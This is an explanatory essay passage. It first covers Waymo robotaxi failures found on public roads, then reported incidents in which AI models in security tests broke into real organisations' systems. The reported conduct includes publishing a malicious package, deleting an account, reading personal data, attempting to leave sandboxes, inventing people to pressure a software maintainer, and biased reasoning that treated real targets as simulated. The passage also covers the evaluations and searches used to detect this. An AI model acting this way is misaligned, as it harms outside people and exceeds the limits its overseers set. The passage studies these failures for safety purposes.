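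A later failure involved a person as well as the software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. A test of the driving software alone, or one with an assistant who always answered correctly, could not have produced this failure.

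Waymo had also tested its cars with real buses. The district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session in December, but an official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for the summer for part of that time.

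These counts don't show how often the cars fail when they meet a stopped school bus, because the filings don't include the number of encounters. They also don't show that the cars are worse than human drivers. In the January incident, five human drivers also passed the bus.

### A power cut in San Francisco

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stalled at once. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at the same time that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

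This can happen even if each car rarely needs help. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help per hour, at random times. On average, about 17 need help at once, so 35 assistants will almost always be enough. If a power cut makes each car ask for help every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute, but the assistants can handle only 35, so the queue grows by 65 a minute. A developer who tested one car at one dark traffic light would not see the queue.

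### Floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it anyway. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so this fault in how the software responds to detected water may have gone unnoticed for years.

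The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. It also suspended its San Antonio service. It later resumed driving there without customers, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). In mid-May, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

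The problem recurred within a month. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta and several Waymo cars got stuck. One passenger told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that her car entered floodwater three times in one trip. Waymo said it had to recover only one car and that a handful of others were delayed. It halted service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, and resumed in Atlanta after a week.

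Waymo told AJC that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo uses other inputs besides these alerts, but the case shows that when a system avoids hazards by predicting where they will occur, the car still has to respond correctly to the water in front of it if the prediction fails. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

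### New roads and new weather

Crash rates from one mix of roads and weather may not apply to another. About 89% of the miles in Waymo's safety data come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, with only 3% from Atlanta and none from San Antonio. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, only 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads, so that record contains little about rain, let alone floods. Human drivers had a similar share of their crashes on wet roads, so the figure doesn't show that Waymo's cars handle rain unusually well or badly.

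Freeways were another change. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, and its own safety comparison still excludes them. In spring 2026, cars began driving into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

- On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April.
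- Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both.
- Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. It began installing a fix on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

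After the April incidents, Waymo took measures to address closures, including planned ones, but the May incidents also involved how the software weighed one hazard against another. The school-bus fault was similar, because the software prioritised keeping out of a bus's way over staying still. A test that checks only whether a car recognises a bus, floodwater or a row of cones would miss this kind of error.

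Waymo acknowledges that driving on real roads can't reveal every unusual situation. It says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it uses simulations with responsive traffic to find some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them. The recall reports don't show whether Waymo's simulations left out the situations they describe, sampled them too rarely or made them too easy.

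### One failure in many cars

The usual calculations treat each mile as an independent trial. That is a reasonable approximation for many common crashes, such as another driver running into a robotaxi. It fails when one cause affects many cars, as when seven entered construction zones on the same day. Baidu's fleet had the same problem in April 2026, when a malfunction stopped more than 100 of its robotaxis in traffic in Wuhan, China, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

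How long a fleet has operated in each city matters more than its mileage for estimating the risk of a citywide failure. Suppose a fleet has spent three years in each of five cities without one. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 15 city-years, or one every five years in each city. Doubling the fleet would double the miles but add no city-years, so the bound would stay the same.

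For faults introduced by software updates, the sample size is the number of updates. If a company has released 60 updates without a disaster, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of its updates cause one. Even that assumes future updates will be about as risky as past ones.

Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo installed its first school-bus fix across the fleet in 12 days and applied the flood restrictions in one day, which nobody could do with thousands of human drivers. This limits the harm from a fault if the company notices it early and the fix works.

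The low crash rate is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have prevented many ordinary injuries on the streets where they drive. Over 271.3 million miles, they had about 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than the human benchmark predicts. To cancel that benefit, a failure shared across the fleet would have to cause about 55 such crashes, or one for every 70 of the 3,871 cars in the freeway recall. The school-bus fault had caused no collisions when Waymo filed its recall, and nobody was hurt in the San Antonio flood. But a single bad update can reach the whole fleet within days, and miles driven before the update can't reveal a fault it introduces.

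## Four security tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic found some of its AI models' rare failures in security tests, after an error had connected the models to the internet, much as Waymo found its cars' rare failures on public roads. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Its safety tests before release had not indicated that the models would behave this badly.

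### What the models did

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer on a practice network and retrieve hidden data called the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic didn't tell the models which systems were off limits. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in tests of what a model can do.

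The table summarises the incidents as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026):

| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | In that run, it lost access |
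| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach the fictional company through a public software library | Published a malicious package that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
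| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the exit command didn't work | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |

Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic thinks all 15 machines that installed the package belonged to security companies checking new software for malware. The library removed the package within an hour.

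### How Anthropic found the incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, involving six runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

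The review relied on AI agents to search the records, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included the fourth incident, which happened in January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

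Four known incidents are a small test of a search, since a search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Finding all four shows, with 95% confidence, only that the search catches at least 47% of incidents like these. The search might do worse on unfamiliar incidents, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but most of the 481 million records probably came from runs with no open connection or with a task the model could complete properly. To calculate how often the models fail when they have an open connection and no legitimate way to finish, Anthropic would need to count the runs that met both conditions.

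The four incidents are also not independent evidence about test environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one partner built all the exercises, and calls this a supply-chain problem rather than four independent model failures. That is a fair account of how the models got online, but it doesn't explain why they attacked the systems they found there.

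### What the safety tests lacked

Anthropic says it had never tested its models in a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated and had no intended solution within its scope. Running the existing tests more often would not have revealed the problem, because none of them covered this combination.

Before release, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with the missing conditions, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

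Some of the missing conditions arise only in long runs. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions before it found the real company, and the research model took nearly 500 before it discovered that its target was gone. Anthropic is now adding tests that last thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as specified, and tests with several agents.

It has also asked outside testers to confirm that each exercise is solvable and to state which systems a model may attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends giving instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the environment that could be false. These rules should make security exercises safer, but they also remove the conditions that exposed the problem. Developers who want to study how a model behaves under those conditions must recreate them in a sealed simulation.

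### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, so it thought they were arguably reasonable to treat real systems as simulated. It was also cautiously optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped on its own.

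By the end of August, Anthropic thought that two alignment problems had also contributed. In September it described the first as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The second was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

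Researchers later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool reply from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the replies to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of cases. It had attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question of whether it was real in the rest.

The researchers also resampled the runs. They returned to a chosen point in the record, changed what the model had been shown, and let it continue with simulated replies from its tools.

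| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but went ahead about 45% of the time either way |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
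| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It interacted with the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | It interacted with the target in 23% of reruns, mostly by just reading pages |
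| Research model | The real company's details replaced with fictional ones | It never stopped, compared with 5.5% of the time without the change |
| Research model | Permission to abandon a broken task without penalty | It always quit within four turns of finding its target gone |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July interpretation. If Mythos 5 had acted because it thought the target was simulated, making it doubt this should have made it more cautious. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, and its behaviour depended mostly on whether it thought it had permission.

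Resampling also weakens the case for optimism about the research model. In reruns of up to ten actions from the point where it had originally recognised the company, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if a model that ignores the evidence once tends to keep ignoring it, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

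The models still behaved differently when the set-up included an explicit statement, a notice or a working exit. In July, Anthropic thought clearer limits in the prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. That may be too hopeful for Mythos 5, whose run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, because the effect of a reminder faded within three turns.

These experiments are limited because each rerun began with the model's earlier actions already in its record, which may have encouraged it to continue, and because the researchers used other language models to classify most of the results. Anthropic also looked for signs of unspoken doubt in the models' internal activity, but found only weak evidence. It found no sign that a model in the four incidents had pursued a goal of its own or tried to hide its actions.

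### Rebuilding the exercise

Anthropic used an internal version of its testing tool Petri to measure how often its models behave this way. One AI model, the auditor, simulates the tools, websites and people that the tested model encounters, so nothing real is at risk. In the main scenario, the tested model could get the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived someone or broke into an outsider's system.

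Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The gap between the two newer models is well within chance. Anthropic also built scenarios with ordinary coding tasks that a model couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, and a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
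|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |

The results depend heavily on the scenario. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the safer models in the security exercise but the most likely to try to leave its sandbox. A developer who built only the third scenario would have seen no difference between these models.

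### Why 82% is not a forecast

The 82% failure rate applies only to runs that combined an impossible task with an apparently reachable internet, as every run in the test did. Anthropic doesn't know how often these conditions occur together outside the test, but it expects the behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

The rate might be lower even in a real exercise with the same faults, because the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour and can adapt to what the model does, while a misconfigured network does neither.

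The replica also differs from the real incident in a way that is hard to remove, because a model that decides its surroundings are fake is now correct. In every severely harmful run, the tested model had decided that at least part of its surroundings was fake, reasoning that was wrong during the real incident. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but thought the people it met were bots or actors.

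A harmful run could therefore mean that the model would talk itself into attacking real people, or only that it had noticed flaws in the simulation. Anthropic thinks models become more willing to do harm when they conclude they are in a simulation, which would make the rates of harm measured in the replica too high. The newer models reached this conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and when they did, they were less likely to do severe harm.

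### Searching for the cause in training

Anthropic searched its training data and production models back to the Claude 4 series but found no single cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes. They did not become more common as training went on, which suggests training wasn't consistently rewarding them.

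Closer parallels to the incident were much rarer. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that a website or application was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution unavailable.

In those episodes, the websites and applications were simulated. Anthropic suggests that because so much training takes place in simulations, its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Checking whether the internet is real takes effort and brings no reward, as with other precautions against events missing from training.

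Anthropic had already developed some training tasks that could counter this. Each is an ordinary task made impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them. It also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary questions.

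The second version did slightly worse in the alignment tests at the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake. The tests it relied on contained no exercise like those in the incidents, so they could not measure how much the tasks would have helped there.

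In a later experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of these tasks. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was about 5.2 for the saved version, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained with the added tasks.

This is good evidence that the added tasks reduce biased reasoning in simulations, but weaker evidence that they would have prevented the attack. The released Mythos 5 scored slightly better than Opus 4.8 on the same kind of test, yet was far more likely to cause severe harm in the rebuilt exercise. So the score doesn't measure everything that made Mythos 5 worse.

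### Independent evidence

METR agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the period when the incidents occurred. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, but METR had not published its findings by early December. It did publish a short review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review was based only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it isn't an independent check on what happened.

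The best outside evidence comes from a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise in late July with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

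Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. That is a failure rate of 21% on a live network with no auditor trying to provoke the model. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. If they had been independent, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

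In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, so it can happen even when the task is possible.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated AISI's worst case with simulated tools. They added up to 16 statements to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With 16 statements added, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 runs, although it usually said that attacking would harm a real person when asked directly. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

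The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models used when asked about the maintainer, such as treating the use of AI coding tools as a sign of a planted character. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes would probably have favoured both conclusions, so the one-sided pattern supports Anthropic's finding of biased reasoning.

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 is much worse than its successors, but their rates for the successors differ by a factor of 30 or more, partly because Anthropic also counted earlier steps such as faking an identity.

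Two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, never tried to deliver the code. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the rules. With no attempts in 300 runs, the rule of three puts Opus 5.5's failure rate in these exercises below about 1%, or below about 3% if repeats of the same scenario add no information. These bounds may not apply to real networks. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that the exercise was an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.
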